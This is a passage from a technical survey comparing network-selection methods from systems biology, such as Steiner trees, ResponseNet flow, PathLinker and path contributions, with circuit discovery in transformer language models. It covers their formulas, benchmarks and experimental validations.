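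Omics Integrator uses a method from statistical physics, which *On the performance of a cavity method based algorithm* (Biazzo, Braunstein and Zecchina, 2013) compares with other solvers. Each node has two variables, its parent in the tree and its distance from the root. A node outside the tree has no parent. A node's parent must also be in the tree and be one step closer to the root. When every node meets this condition, the selected nodes form a tree, so the algorithm never has to check whether the graph as a whole is connected.

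The algorithm then passes numbers between neighbouring nodes. These numbers estimate how good each choice of parent and distance would be, and the algorithm updates them until they stop changing. The result is exact if the original graph is a tree. On other graphs it is approximate, and the numbers may not settle unless the algorithm gradually reinforces the choices that currently score best. The method also works on directed graphs if the researcher gives each forbidden direction an infinite cost.

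On random graphs of up to 4,000 nodes, message passing came within 0.05% of the optimum, while a Goemans–Williamson variant was always more than 1% off. On 100 difficult graphs of 640 nodes, message passing took 31 seconds on average and came within 1.0% of the best known bound. An exact solver with a limit of about 2,000 seconds took 835 seconds on average, and its answers were on average 5.9% from the bound. Message passing had its largest average error, 2.6%, on a group of graphs where the best tree contained only about 4% of the nodes. This could matter for transformers, because researchers usually want circuits that are a small part of the model.

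#### Exact integer programming

An integer program represents the choice of edges by variables $x_a$, each equal to 1 if the solver keeps edge $a$ and 0 if not. For a directed tree with root $r$, Rehfeldt and Koch (2018), in *Reduction-based exact solution of prize-collecting Steiner tree problems*, use the standard formulation

$$\min\sum_a c_a x_a\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{a\in\delta^-(U)}x_a\ge 1$$

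with one constraint for every group of nodes $U$ that contains a terminal but not the root. Here $\delta^-(U)$ is the set of edges that enter the group from outside, so each constraint requires at least one of them. In the example, if B must be in the answer, the group containing only B forces the solver to keep A→B. To include prizes, Rehfeldt and Koch give each prized node an extra terminal. The solver can connect it at no cost through the prized node, or through a shortcut that costs as much as the prize.

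The number of groups grows exponentially, so the solver starts with only a few constraints. It also allows fractional values of $x_a$ at first. It adds constraints as it finds violations, and splits the problem into cases if fractional values remain. This method, called branch-and-cut, gives a provably optimal answer when it finishes.

Rehfeldt and Koch made this much faster by shrinking the graph first. One of their tests deletes an edge if a cheaper connection can always replace it. In the example, any undirected tree that uses A–B, which costs 0.9, could drop it and reconnect the two resulting parts for at most 0.8, so the test deletes A–B before the search begins. In the directed graph, this replacement is invalid because B can't receive a signal from T. A researcher who uses such a solver on a transformer must make sure that it treats the input as a directed graph from the start. The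 solver's internal conversion to a directed problem doesn't help, because it lets each edge run both ways.

Their solver found the optimum for eight real biological networks, with up to 5,226 nodes and 93,394 edges, in at most 1.5 seconds each. GPT-2 small's component graph, with 158 nodes and about 32,000 edges, is small by this standard. An attribution graph with millions of edges would need pruning first.

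### A comparison of solvers on a protein network

Sadeghi and Fröhlich (2013), in *Steiner tree methods for optimal sub-network identification*, compared several solvers on a human network of about 13,000 proteins and 400,000 interactions. They gave every edge the same weight, so the best tree was the one with the fewest edges. To create each test case, they took random walks through the network and marked 5 to 150 of the visited proteins as terminals.

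The best of the fast methods was one of the simplest. It starts from one terminal and repeatedly adds the shortest path from the tree to the nearest terminal still outside it, until the tree includes every terminal. The procedure runs from ten different starting points. Each tree it builds has less than twice as many edges as the smallest possible tree connecting the terminals.

In practice it did far better than this bound. On samples of around 30 nodes, small enough for an exhaustive search, its trees in most settings were not significantly larger than the optimum. It also ran about 10,000 times faster than the exhaustive search.

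Solvers for the prize-collecting problem returned smaller networks, partly because they left out some terminals. Sadeghi and Fröhlich tried to connect a set of genes that predicts breast cancer outcome. Their network contained 38 of these genes. The simple method connected all 38 with a tree of 64 proteins. An exact prize-collecting solver returned 40 proteins, which included only 28 of the 38. On a second set, with 170 genes in the network, the exact solver had not finished after a week.

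These results are a good reason to try the shortest-path method first when every terminal is trustworthy. They are weaker evidence about which solver is best, because the methods solved two different problems and a smaller network isn't necessarily more accurate. The long running times are also out of date, since Rehfeldt and Koch achieved shorter ones five years later, though on smaller networks. The shortest-path method would need adapting for a transformer, since the current tree may not be able to reach the nearest terminal in the direction of the computation.

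### Laboratory checks of a brain-tumour network

The brain-tumour network of Huang and colleagues shows the whole procedure from measurement to experiment. Its terminals were phosphorylated proteins and candidate transcription factors. Each phosphorylated protein's prize depended on how much its phosphorylation differed between the cell line with the active mutant receptor and the line with the disabled one.

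To find the transcription factors, the team first located 12,807 stretches of DNA that were more accessible in one line than in the other. They searched these for the sequence patterns that transcription factors bind, and tested whether good matches were associated with changes in the activity of nearby genes. This gave 185 patterns, which the team used to identify candidate proteins. They assigned larger prizes to proteins with stronger associations.

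An exact branch-and-cut solver then found the best tree. The team solved the problem ten more times, each time requiring 15% of the nodes to differ from the best solution, and merged all the results. The merged network has 172 nodes and 199 interactions. A tree with 172 nodes has 171 edges, so at least 28 of the interactions are there only because of the merging. The search kept about three quarters of the phosphorylated proteins but only a fifth of the candidate transcription factors. Simply taking all direct partners of the phosphorylated proteins would have given 2,554 proteins.

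To test the result, the team ranked every protein in the interactome by how closely it was connected to the network, and chose drugs against proteins at different ranks. Six of the seven drugs against top-ranked proteins reduced cell viability by at least 40%, while drugs against lower-ranked proteins reduced it by 10 to 50%. A drug against a protein that all cells need would also kill these cells, so comparing the two cell lines is more informative. The team could do this for four of the drugs against top-ranked proteins. Three were more toxic to the cells with the active receptor, and about half the dose had the same effect in those cells.

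They also directly examined one Steiner node, p300, a protein that helps control gene activity. It had no measured phosphate and was not among the candidate transcription factors, yet it ranked highest of 937 regulators of transcription. They mapped where p300 binds to DNA in the cells with the active receptor. The binding sites were concentrated in regions that were more accessible in these cells than in the other cell line, as expected if p300 takes part in the response. They did not map p300 in the other cell line, so they could not show that the receptor changes where p300 binds.

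This experiment also gave some evidence about edges. p300 doesn't attach to DNA directly, so other proteins have to bring it there. Among the 20 sequence patterns that best predicted its position, at least eight belonged to p300's partners inside the network and only one to a partner outside it. This excess is modest because the network already contained 33 of the 52 partner patterns.

Some Steiner nodes fail such a test. In their study of eight tumours, Tuncbag and colleagues found that MEK1 was more active in seven. They also found the protein S100A4 in the networks of two tumours, but protein measurements showed high levels of it in only one of the two.

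### Using Steiner trees on a transformer

No published study appears to have run a Steiner-tree solver on a transformer or any other neural network, so evidence about how well the method would work on them is indirect.

The Steiner tree method is attractive mainly because it can keep a step that scored poorly. In the directed example, the solver keeps A→B, despite its score of 0.1, because other evidence supports both A and B. A researcher can then patch this edge in a few runs of the model to find out whether it is a real step that the scoring missed, whereas Huang and colleagues had to do a separate laboratory experiment for each protein.

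The benefit is less clear for Steiner nodes. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs, so a researcher can patch every one of them without a tree. A method that proposes overlooked nodes is more useful in graphs of neurons or learned features, which may have hundreds of thousands of nodes.

Even there, the solver may propose few of them. Most pairs of proteins have no direct interaction, so an algorithm has to go through other proteins to connect them. In a transformer, nearly every component has a direct edge to every later one. Suppose that this direct edge has a score of $s$, and a detour through another node has scores of $s_1$ and $s_2$. With costs of $1-s$, the detour is cheaper only if

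$$s_1+s_2>1+s$$

which is impossible when both scores are below 0.5. If most scores are small, the cheapest way to collect a prize is often to attach the node straight to the embedding and leave it as a dead end. With costs of $-\log s$, the condition is $s_1s_2>s$, which is much easier to meet. For a direct score of 0.001 and two steps of 0.1, the detour costs 4.6 and the direct edge 6.9. Whether the answer contains any Steiner nodes can thus depend more on the cost formula than on the model.

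A more serious limitation is that a tree can't show two routes that split and rejoin, because each node in an arborescence has at most one incoming edge. If the model in the example used both S→H→T and S→A→B→T, the tree would leave out the last step of one of them. Transformers often combine signals. For example, an attention head computes its attention weights by comparing information from two positions, which may come from different earlier components. A tree can keep only one of these inputs, and the head may not work without the other.

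This loss would probably be large in real models. A tree that connects 1,000 nodes has 999 edges, but Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between that many neurons for a reasonably faithful circuit.

Cells also have converging routes, and biologists have found ways to recover the ones a tree leaves out. Tuncbag and colleagues note that their algorithm "will never include redundant paths", so it connects each downstream protein to only one receptor. They removed the selected receptors from the interactome, alone and in pairs, solved the problem again each time and merged the results. When they removed EGFR, another receptor, PDGFRB, replaced it at the root of the same tree. The merged result shows two possible routes, but not whether the cell needs both or whether either is enough. In a transformer, patching the routes separately and together would answer that question.

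A simpler remedy is to use the tree only to choose the nodes. *Performance Assessment of the Network Reconstruction Approaches on Various Interactomes* describes the "augmented forest" of Omics Integrator 2, which restores every interactome edge between the selected proteins. In the example, this fixes the undirected answer because restoring A→B completes the second route. This works only because the search happened to select all the nodes on both routes. In a transformer, it would also restore an edge between nearly every pair of selected components, so the researcher would need another method to choose among the edges.

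Finally, the total the solver minimises doesn't measure what a circuit does. Biologists have the same problem, since an edge weight based on the evidence for an interaction can't show which protein affects the other. *Causal network models of SARS-CoV-2 expression and aging* (Belyaeva, Cammarata et al., 2021) therefore treats the Steiner tree as an intermediate step in a search for drugs against COVID-19. It uses the tree to connect genes whose activity changes with infection and with age, then applies separate causal inference methods to find which drug targets lie upstream of those genes.

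Attribution scores are closer to causes, but a tree's total edge cost still does not predict how the model will behave when only those edges remain. Using logarithms doesn't solve this, because the sum of $-\log s$ over a branching tree corresponds to the product of the shares on all its branches, which the model doesn't compute. In the undirected example, the tree with the lowest total contained two components that had no effect on the output. A solver can prove that a tree has the lowest total, but checking whether the tree reproduces the behaviour requires running the model with the other edges replaced.

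## Selecting a mechanism with network flow and strongest paths

Network flow and strongest-path methods return subgraphs that are *source-to-target connected*, meaning that every kept edge lies on a directed route from an input to the output. Several routes can lead into the same node, so these subgraphs can show routes that split and rejoin. Steiner trees can't show such routes, and some of their branches may stop short of the output. However, most network flow and strongest-path methods don't reward including marked nodes along the way.

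### Minimum-cost flow in ResponseNet

In *Bridging the gap between high-throughput genetic and transcriptional data reveals cellular pathways*, Yeger-Lotem, Riva and colleagues (2009) wanted to connect two kinds of experiment that tend to identify different genes. Genetic screens, which alter genes and record how cells respond, tend to find genes that regulate a response, while measurements of gene activity often find metabolic genes that change as a result. The team studied yeast cells that produce alpha-synuclein, a protein implicated in Parkinson's disease. They screened for genes that alter cell survival when overactive, then searched known interactions for routes from these genes to those whose activity had changed.

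Their method, ResponseNet, treats the search as a problem of sending fluid through pipes. It adds an artificial source $S$ with an edge to every gene from the screen, and an artificial sink $T$ with an edge from every gene whose activity changed. Each edge from $i$ to $j$ has a score $w_{ij}$, a capacity $c_{ij}$ and an unknown flow $f_{ij}$. The solver chooses the flows that minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)}-\log(w_{ij})\,f_{ij}\;-\;\gamma\sum_i f_{Si}$$

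subject to

$$\sum_j f_{ji}=\sum_j f_{ij}\ \text{ for every node } i \text{ except } S \text{ and } T,\qquad 0\le f_{ij}\le c_{ij}$$

The first sum is the total cost of transport, which is higher on doubtful edges. The second is the flow leaving the source, and $\gamma$ is the reward per unit sent. A route is worth using only if its cost per unit is below $\gamma$, so raising $\gamma$ gives larger networks. The conservation rule requires whatever enters a node to leave it, which rules out dead ends. Every term is a flow multiplied by a constant, so this is a linear program, and solvers can find the exact optimum in polynomial time. No known algorithm can do this for Steiner trees.

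The capacities determine how far the flow spreads. Patil, Kumagai and colleagues (2013), in *Linking Transcriptional Changes over Time in Stimulated Dendritic Cells*, implemented ResponseNet to compare it with their own method. They based the capacities of the artificial edges on the experimental data and gave every other edge a capacity of 1. If the capacities inside the network are too high to restrict the flow, each unit takes the shortest available path, and the result is little more than a collection of these paths.

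Patil and colleagues' own method adds a requirement that might be useful in a transformer. They stimulated mouse immune cells with a bacterial molecule and sorted the responding genes by when their activity changed most. The flow had to run from early genes to late ones through at least one gene from the middle period. The resulting network contained 62 of 125 regulators that an earlier study had identified experimentally, and about half of the network's genes had shown no significant change in activity. An interpretability researcher could similarly force the flow through a component that patching has shown to matter, which would partly serve the purpose of prizes in a Steiner tree.

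Biologists have also found that the selected network depends heavily on which edges are available. In *ResponseNet v.3*, Basha, Mauer and colleagues (2019) linked 34 genes that cause muscular dystrophy to 97 genes whose activity differs in patients. Using a whole-body interactome, they found a connecting network with 86 intermediate molecules. When they kept only the protein interactions possible in skeletal muscle, the network had 33, and some of the routes were new. One new route led from a known disease gene through a group of proteins that other studies had already linked to the condition, but that the flow in the larger network had bypassed. Attribution scores are already specific to a prompt or a task, so a transformer's graph needs this filtering less.

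### Flow through the example graph

The example graph from the earlier sections has three routes from S to T. Suppose each edge has a capacity equal to its score $s$ and a cost of $1-s$ per unit of flow. A route can carry no more flow than the capacity of its lowest-capacity edge.

| Route | Cost per unit | Capacity | Flow if one unit must arrive | Flow if γ = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S→H→T | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
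| S→A→B→T | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| S→C→T | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the researcher requires one unit to arrive, the solver fills the lowest-cost route first, then the next lowest, and sends the remaining 0.3 through C, for a total cost of 0.48 + 0.11 + 0.36 = 0.95. Some biologists use this version, which fixes the amount of flow. *Alternative splicing liberates a cryptic cytoplasmic isoform of mitochondrial MECR* (2022), for example, uses it to connect 23 proteins that bind to part of the influenza virus with 2,179 host-cell proteins that affect infection.

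With a reward instead of a fixed amount, the solver includes or excludes each route independently. At $\gamma=1.15$, a unit sent through H gains 0.35 and one sent through A and B gains 0.05, but a unit sent through C would lose 0.05. The solver therefore keeps the first two routes and sends 0.7 units in all. A reward of 1.05 would leave only H, and one of 1.25 would add C. Patil and colleagues had to tune $\gamma$ together with a second constant. They tried every combination of values from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. From the networks in which fewer than 1% of the edges were unreliable, they chose the one with the most sources.

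The cost formula matters as much as the reward. With ResponseNet's logarithmic costs, the solver would send 0.6 of the one unit through H and 0.4 through C, and nothing from A to B. Without capacities, it would send the whole unit through H under either formula. So the solver splits a fixed amount of flow across routes only because of the capacities, and it isn't obvious what they should represent in a transformer.

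### Ranking whole routes with PathLinker

*Pathways on demand* (Ritz, Poirel and colleagues, 2016) introduces PathLinker, which ranks complete paths and does not use capacities. Given a directed interactome, a list of receptors and a list of transcriptional regulators (proteins that control gene activity), the algorithm finds the $k$ highest-scoring paths from any receptor to any regulator. A path's score is the product of its edge scores. If each edge has length $-\log w$, where $w$ is its score, these are the $k$ shortest paths.

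PathLinker finds these paths with a method that Jin Yen published in 1971. The lecture slides *CS 5854: PathLinker* (Murali, 2025) explain it step by step. The algorithm first finds the shortest path. The next shortest must branch off from a known path at some node, so the algorithm goes through the nodes of the latest path in turn. At each node, it keeps the path up to that point, blocks the edges that known paths with the same beginning take next, and finds the shortest remaining route to the target. It adds each result to a list of candidates, then picks the shortest candidate as the next path.

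In the example graph with logarithmic costs, the shortest path is S→H→T. If the algorithm blocks S→H, the best remaining path from S is S→C→T. H has no other outgoing edge, so S→C→T is the second path. Blocking both S→H and S→C gives S→A→B→T as the third. Costs of $1-s$ reverse the order of the second and third paths, so a researcher who keeps two paths gets H and C with logarithmic costs, but H and A–B with costs of $1-s$.

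PathLinker merges the $k$ paths into a network and ranks each edge by the first path in which it appears. Increasing $k$ can only add edges, so researchers can expand the network gradually. Ritz and colleagues computed 20,000 paths for each pathway. They needed so many because the paths share many edges.

### A test on curated pathways

Ritz and colleagues tested PathLinker on 15 human pathways from NetPath, a curated database. Their interactome had 12,046 proteins and 152,094 directed edges. For each pathway, they gave each method only the receptors and regulators, then checked how many of the pathway's interactions it recovered. Recall is the share of the pathway's interactions that a method returns, and precision is the share of the returned interactions that belong to the pathway.

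Five rival methods, including ResponseNet and a prize-collecting Steiner forest, had a recall below 0.1. They are designed to produce compact networks, which lowers their recall when they return one route and the database lists several. PathLinker had a precision of 0.42 at a recall of 0.3, and 0.28 at a recall of 0.6. Its precision is somewhat inflated because the team counted only a sample of the interactions outside each pathway as possible errors, but some apparent errors may be real interactions that curators have not yet added.

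The closest competitor was a random walk that starts at the receptors, follows edges at random and sometimes jumps back to the start. It matched PathLinker's precision at most levels of recall and exceeded it at some low ones. But its network often failed to reach the regulators, recovering 38% of them in the first 1,000 ranked interactions, compared with PathLinker's 90%. The comparison is uneven because the walk's formula, given in Murali's slides, uses the receptors but not the regulators, so nothing steers it towards them. The result is good evidence that a network can score well on precision and recall without connecting receptors to regulators, but weaker evidence that PathLinker captures more of the pathway.

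The results also depended on reliable end points. When the team removed 30% of the receptors and regulators from the input, precision at a recall of 0.6 fell from 0.28 to 0.22. In a transformer, the researcher usually knows the output exactly but still has to choose the sources by choosing a corrupted prompt.

Ritz and colleagues tested PathLinker in the laboratory on the pathway that responds to signalling proteins called Wnts. Its 59th path ran from a receptor, Ryk, through CFTR to a protein called Dab2. CFTR is a chloride channel known for its role in cystic fibrosis, and neither NetPath nor KEGG, a second database, included it in the pathway. Using CFTR as bait, the team pulled both Ryk and Dab2 out of human cells, which showed that the three proteins associate. Silencing the gene for Ryk reduced the pathway's activity in response to four of the 11 Wnts tested, while silencing the gene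 for CFTR or Dab2 increased it in response to nearly all of them.

The path therefore contained proteins that matter but did not show which promote the signal and which restrain it. PathLinker's edge scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, so their product can't be negative.

### Why the strengths along a path multiply

Multiplying the scores along a route makes sense in a transformer as well as in an interactome, but for a different reason. If each score in the example graph is the amount a node changes when the node before it rises by one unit, and all these effects are linear, then the effect along a route is the product of its scores. When S rises by 1, A rises by 0.9, B by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and T by 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081.

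T rises by 0.36 through H (about 60% of the total effect), 0.16 through C (27%) and 0.081 through A and B (13%), and these effects add up to 0.601. The ranking from $-\log s$ is therefore the right one for chained linear effects, while the sum of $1-s$ does not correspond to anything the network computes. Flow capacities let a route carry as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, so the route through H could carry 0.6 although its effect on T is only 0.36.

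This reasoning applies to the weights in an attribution graph but not to edge attribution scores. It also doesn't protect against scoring errors. If saturation has made the score of A→B too low, the product for the whole route is too low as well, and the prizes on A and B don't affect the ranking.

### Maximum flow on attention graphs

*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025), the closest transformer counterpart to ResponseNet, uses flow to find which words in a text influenced a prediction. It builds a graph with one node for each token position at each layer. The capacity of an edge between two positions depends on the attention between them, averaged over the heads of that layer. The method then computes the maximum flow between the top layer and the input tokens. A token's importance score is the amount of flow that passes through it.

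They compare three choices of capacity: the attention weights, the positive part of their gradients, and the positive part of each weight multiplied by its gradient. One variant did better than earlier attribution methods in most of their comparisons on text classification. The method works on encoder-only transformers, which process a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. It scores tokens and does not extract a circuit. It couldn't show which components produce the output, because its graph averages over heads and has no nodes for MLPs.

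There can also be more than one maximum flow. In the example graph, the three routes can carry 1.1 units in all. If only one unit is available at S, a maximum flow can leave out the A–B route, or use it fully and send 0.1 less through H or C. Maximizing flow therefore doesn't determine whether the mechanism includes A→B. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that such ties are frequent in practice. Building the same graph with its edges forwards or backwards gave the same total flow but could give different flows along individual edges.

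They solve this by adding a *log barrier*, a penalty that becomes infinite as the flow on an edge approaches zero or its capacity. The penalised problem has exactly one solution, and its token scores are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit fairly among contributors. The barrier is a drawback for circuit extraction because it forces some flow through every usable edge. The solution therefore spreads over the whole graph, and the researcher still has to choose a threshold to get a small circuit.

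Transport costs favour smaller networks and break many of the ties. Patil and colleagues searched for other optimal solutions to their minimum-cost flow problem. These kept a median of 97% of the genes and 93% of the edges. The choice among tied solutions therefore made little difference in their data, but a transformer with many similar components could have more ties.

### How far the flow analogy holds

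Attribution can be treated as a conserved flow if the researcher defines it that way. In a scaled attribution graph, for example, the shares entering each node sum to 1. If the output starts with one unit of credit and every node passes its credit back in proportion to these shares, the scaling guarantees that the credit reaching the tokens and error nodes adds up to one unit, whatever the model does.

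The information itself is not conserved, because components can copy it. An attention head adds its output to the residual stream once, and every later component at that position can read all of it, even if other components have already done so. Under a capacity limit, however, flow sent to one component is unavailable to another.

Cells also break the conservation rule. One active ERK molecule can add phosphates to many targets in turn, so the signal can grow as it spreads. Biologists treat the flow as bookkeeping. *Chapter 5: Network Biology Approach to Complex Diseases* (2012), a review, interprets the fraction of flow on a path as the probability that the signal takes that path.

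That interpretation suits routes that are alternatives, but an attention head may need two routes at once. A minimum-cost flow treats them as interchangeable and sends as much as it can through the lower-cost one, so it can leave out an input the head needs. Capacities may force the solver to keep both routes, but not because the head needs both.

Negative contributions are also a problem, since a flow can't be less than zero. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht set negative gradient values to zero before computing capacities. Suppose S suppresses a component X with a weight of −0.8, and X suppresses T with a weight of −0.8. The two effects combine to raise T by 0.64, which is more than any route in the example graph contributes. Setting negative weights to zero removes this route. Taking absolute values keeps it but makes it look the same as a route that lowers T by 0.64.

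### Complete Path Contribution

A path score can keep its sign and still add up to the output. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, start with an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, such as a black image. They move the input in a straight line from one to the other, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The contribution of a path through nodes $i_0, i_1,\dots,i_L$, one in each layer, is

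$$C_{i_0,\dots,i_L}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial A^L_{i_L}}{\partial A^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}}\cdots\frac{\partial A^1_{i_1}}{\partial A^0_{i_0}}\,\frac{\partial A^0_{i_0}}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

where $A^l_{i}$ is the activation of node $i$ in layer $l$. Each fraction says how strongly one node on the path responds to the one before it, and the last says how fast the input itself changes. The integral adds up their product over the whole journey from the baseline. In a linear network, the derivatives are constant, and the contribution is just the product of the weights times the change in the input, as in the example graph.

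The contributions of all paths sum to the difference between the output for $x$ and the output for $x'$. This difference is the integral of the output's rate of change with respect to $\alpha$. By the chain rule, that rate is a sum over all paths, with one product of derivatives for each path. Integrating each term gives the contribution of its path.

Liu and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds at every level of detail. They define a subnetwork's contribution as the sum of the contributions of the complete paths it contains. The contributions of all paths through a neuron add up to that neuron's contribution, and the contributions of all neurons in a layer add up to the output difference. With the corrupted prompt as the baseline, the path contributions should also add up to the difference between the two answers.

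This gives researchers a known total to compare their paths against, which PathLinker lacks. But a circuit could account for nearly all of the output difference and still fail a faithfulness test that replaces everything outside it, because the derivatives are computed with all of the complete network's activations intact, and the replacement changes them.

### Searching for the strongest paths

A network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons and 784 input pixels has about 10²⁸ paths, far too many to list. Fast algorithms can find the exact longest paths in a graph without loops if each path's length is a sum of one term per edge. Taking the logarithm would give such a sum if each path had a single product. But each path has an integral, which a computer approximates by adding up the products at many values of $\alpha$, and the logarithm of that sum does not separate into one term per edge.

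Liu and colleagues use a best-first search instead. It builds paths from the input, one node at a time, and calculates the most that any continuation could contribute. For a partial path ending at node $i$ in layer $l$, the limit is

$$|C_p|\le\sum_t|v_t|\,R^l_i(t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the product so far at step $t$ of the integral, including the change in the input, and $R^l_i(t)$ is the largest product of any route from $i$ to the output at that step. The algorithm computes all the values of $R$ once, working backwards from the output.

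It then keeps a queue of partial paths and always extends the one with the highest limit. When a path is complete, its exact contribution replaces its limit. If a complete path reaches the front of the queue, no remaining path can be stronger, because its contribution is at least as large as every remaining limit. The first $k$ complete paths to reach the front are the $k$ strongest.

In the example graph, the limits after one step are 0.36 for S→H, 0.16 for S→C and 0.081 for S→A. The algorithm extends S→H first and finds a complete path with a value of 0.36, so it has the strongest path without looking beyond C or A. With many integration steps the limits are looser, because the best continuation at one step may not be the best at another. The answer is still correct, but the search may spend time on partial paths that don't end up in the result. The running time grew in proportion to $k$,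 and the largest network tested, which had 10²⁸ paths, ran on a laptop.

### Paths that cancel

Path contributions can reveal effects that disappear when researchers look at one node at a time. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has inputs $a$ and $b$, a hidden unit $c$ and an output

$$d=a+b-ab$$

If 0 means off and 2 means on, this is an *exclusive or*: $d$ is 2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. There are four paths, since each input can affect $d$ directly or through $c$. With a baseline of zero, the total contribution of $a$ is

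$$\int_0^1 a(1-\alpha b)\,d\alpha=a\left(1-\frac{b}{2}\right)$$

When $b=2$, this is zero whatever the value of $a$, so a researcher who scored only nodes would conclude that $a$ does not matter there. Using path scores, Liu and colleagues found a region where the direct path from $a$ lowers $d$ and the path through $c$ raises it by the same amount, so cutting either path alone would change the output.

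A non-negative flow can't represent this result. It would either leave out the negative path or count it as positive, and in both cases the total for $a$ would be wrong.

The same thing happened in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One neuron was often active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the network's score for "3". The neuron had 16,384 paths to that score through the next two layers. Their positive and negative contributions were both large and almost cancelled. Some neurons further along had a small total for the same reason, while others had only weak paths, and scores for single neurons would not separate these cases.

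Grey, white and average images gave similar positive and negative totals, so the cancellation did not depend on using a black baseline. The signs of individual paths were less stable. On a few images, almost every path changed sign when the baseline changed, because the neuron's activation on the image lay between its activations on the two baselines. The same reversal could plausibly occur in a language model when corrupted prompts serve as baselines.

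Language models contain opposing components. Liu and colleagues note that when GPT-2 small names the person who receives an object, some heads copy the correct name to the output while others suppress the token that the model is about to predict. They add that disabling one head often makes others compensate. Removing a head can therefore change the output little even if its direct contribution is large.

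A list of the $k$ strongest paths by absolute value would include both sides of a cancellation, but not necessarily in equal numbers. Adding paths one by one can also take the running total above the true output and back, so a total close to the true output doesn't mean the remaining paths are unimportant. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately is safer.

### From image classifiers to language models

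Liu and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, not on language models. The retina model has two hidden layers with 16 cell types each, which gives 256 paths to an output cell. For one output cell at one moment, three paths were enough to reproduce the pattern of light it responded to, with a correlation of 0.95. The strongest inhibitory paths went through the same second-layer cell types as the strongest excitatory ones, and became active just as the excitation peaked. The paths could therefore show where excitation and inhibition met and how much they cancelled each other.

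Their test closest to a language model used a vision transformer, which has attention heads but classifies images. They chose two of its layers at a time and grouped the paths by whether they passed through a head in each layer or bypassed the heads through the residual stream. With layers 1 and 10 and images of pill bottles, paths that bypassed the heads in both layers carried nearly all of the output. Paths through a head in both layers contributed little in total, and their contributions changed sign from one image to another. A search for the strongest paths in a language model could therefore return mostly paths with few components and miss long paths that matter only for some prompts.

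Liu and colleagues note that the path score is equivalent to the "influence paths" that Lu and colleagues used in 2020 to study how LSTMs, an older type of language model, match verbs to their subjects. A follow-up in 2021 applied a related method to BERT, an encoder-only transformer. The combination of completeness at every level with the new search remains untested on language models.

That search would be harder in a transformer for two reasons. First, each node in the digit network holds one number, so each step of a path has one derivative, but an attention head in GPT-2 small writes a vector of 768 numbers, and its effect on a later component is a matrix of derivatives. The search would need a bound on the product of these matrices, which is likely to be looser and so make the search slower. Second, approximating the integral accurately may take many steps. In the vision transformer,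 the path contributions for pill bottles missed the true total by 1.8% with 128 steps and by 0.2% with 512. Mueller and colleagues used only 5 steps for their edge scores.

Attribution graphs avoid both difficulties because each feature has a single activation and the effects between features are linear. A researcher could run PathLinker's method almost unchanged on the graph, using only token embeddings as sources, ranking paths by absolute strength and multiplying the original signs separately. This is a proposal, and the paths would lack anything the graph omits.

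Choosing $k$ would still take some care, because many of the strongest paths may be small variations on one another, as they were in PathLinker's interactome. *StrongestPath* (2021), a tool for protein networks, needs less computation. It runs only two shortest-path searches, one from the sources and one back from the targets. Adding the two distances to an edge's length gives the length of the best route through that edge. A researcher can then keep every edge whose best route is nearly as strong as the strongest overall, without listing any paths. In the example graph with logarithmic lengths, a limit of 2 would keep the routes through H and C and drop the one through A and B.

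Selecting the strongest paths works well when a few strong routes carry the effect, but it could fail when thousands of weak ones carry it together. No published result appears to show how many routes a language model needs for a typical behaviour. Integer programs for circuits instead select edges by their total score and require them to be connected. With either method, patching the selected routes separately and then together would show whether their effects add up, cancel or depend on one another.

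## Enforcing connection in transformer circuit discovery

Most circuit searches score every edge of a transformer and keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. These may not include a complete path from input to output, so researchers either build the circuit backward from the output, one edge at a time, or have a solver choose all the edges together under rules that keep them connected. Unlike a Steiner tree, neither method gives prizes to marked nodes.

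### Greedy selection from the output

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes the greedy method. The circuit starts as the output node alone. At each step, the algorithm adds the unused edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit, along with its source node. It stops after a set number of edges.

Every node added this way has a route to the output, but the algorithm may stop before it has connected all of them to the input. Hanna and colleagues therefore delete any node that has no kept incoming edge or no kept outgoing edge, and repeat until no such nodes remain. Building forward from the input could instead leave nodes with no route to the output.

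The clean-up can remove many edges. When the team used scores from a single gradient to find the circuit that matches a verb to its subject in GPT-2 small, the clean-up removed every edge from their 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. It kept 807 edges of the 1,000-edge circuit, compared with 916 when they used integrated gradients. The single-gradient method had missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential for this task. One scoring error near the input can therefore ruin a circuit even if its other edges are correct.

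Hanna and colleagues found greedy circuits more faithful than circuits made from the top-scoring edges. Mueller and colleagues found the top-scoring edges good enough for every scoring method in their benchmark except information flow routes. That method scales its scores so that each node's inputs sum to 1, which means an edge can score highly just because it is the main input of an unimportant node. The shares in a scaled attribution graph have the same property, so building backward from the output is safer there too.

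### An integer program for the whole circuit

The greedy algorithm looks only one edge ahead, so it may never reach a strong edge that lies behind a weak one. Nikankin and colleagues instead use an integer program. The variable $x_{uv}$ is 1 if the circuit keeps the edge from $u$ to $v$, and $y_v$ is 1 if it uses node $v$. With $a_{uv}$ for the edge's score, $s$ for the input and $t$ for the output, the solver maximises

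$$\sum_{(u,v)} a_{uv}\,x_{uv}$$

under these constraints:

- $\sum x_{uv}\le k$. The circuit has at most $k$ edges.
- $y_s=y_t=1$. The circuit always includes the input and the output.
- $x_{uv}\le y_u$ and $x_{uv}\le y_v$. Keeping an edge means using the nodes at both ends.
- $\sum_v x_{uv}\ge y_u$ for every node $u$ except the output. Each used node keeps at least one outgoing edge.
- $\sum_u x_{uv}\ge y_v$ for every node $v$ except the input. Each used node keeps at least one incoming edge.
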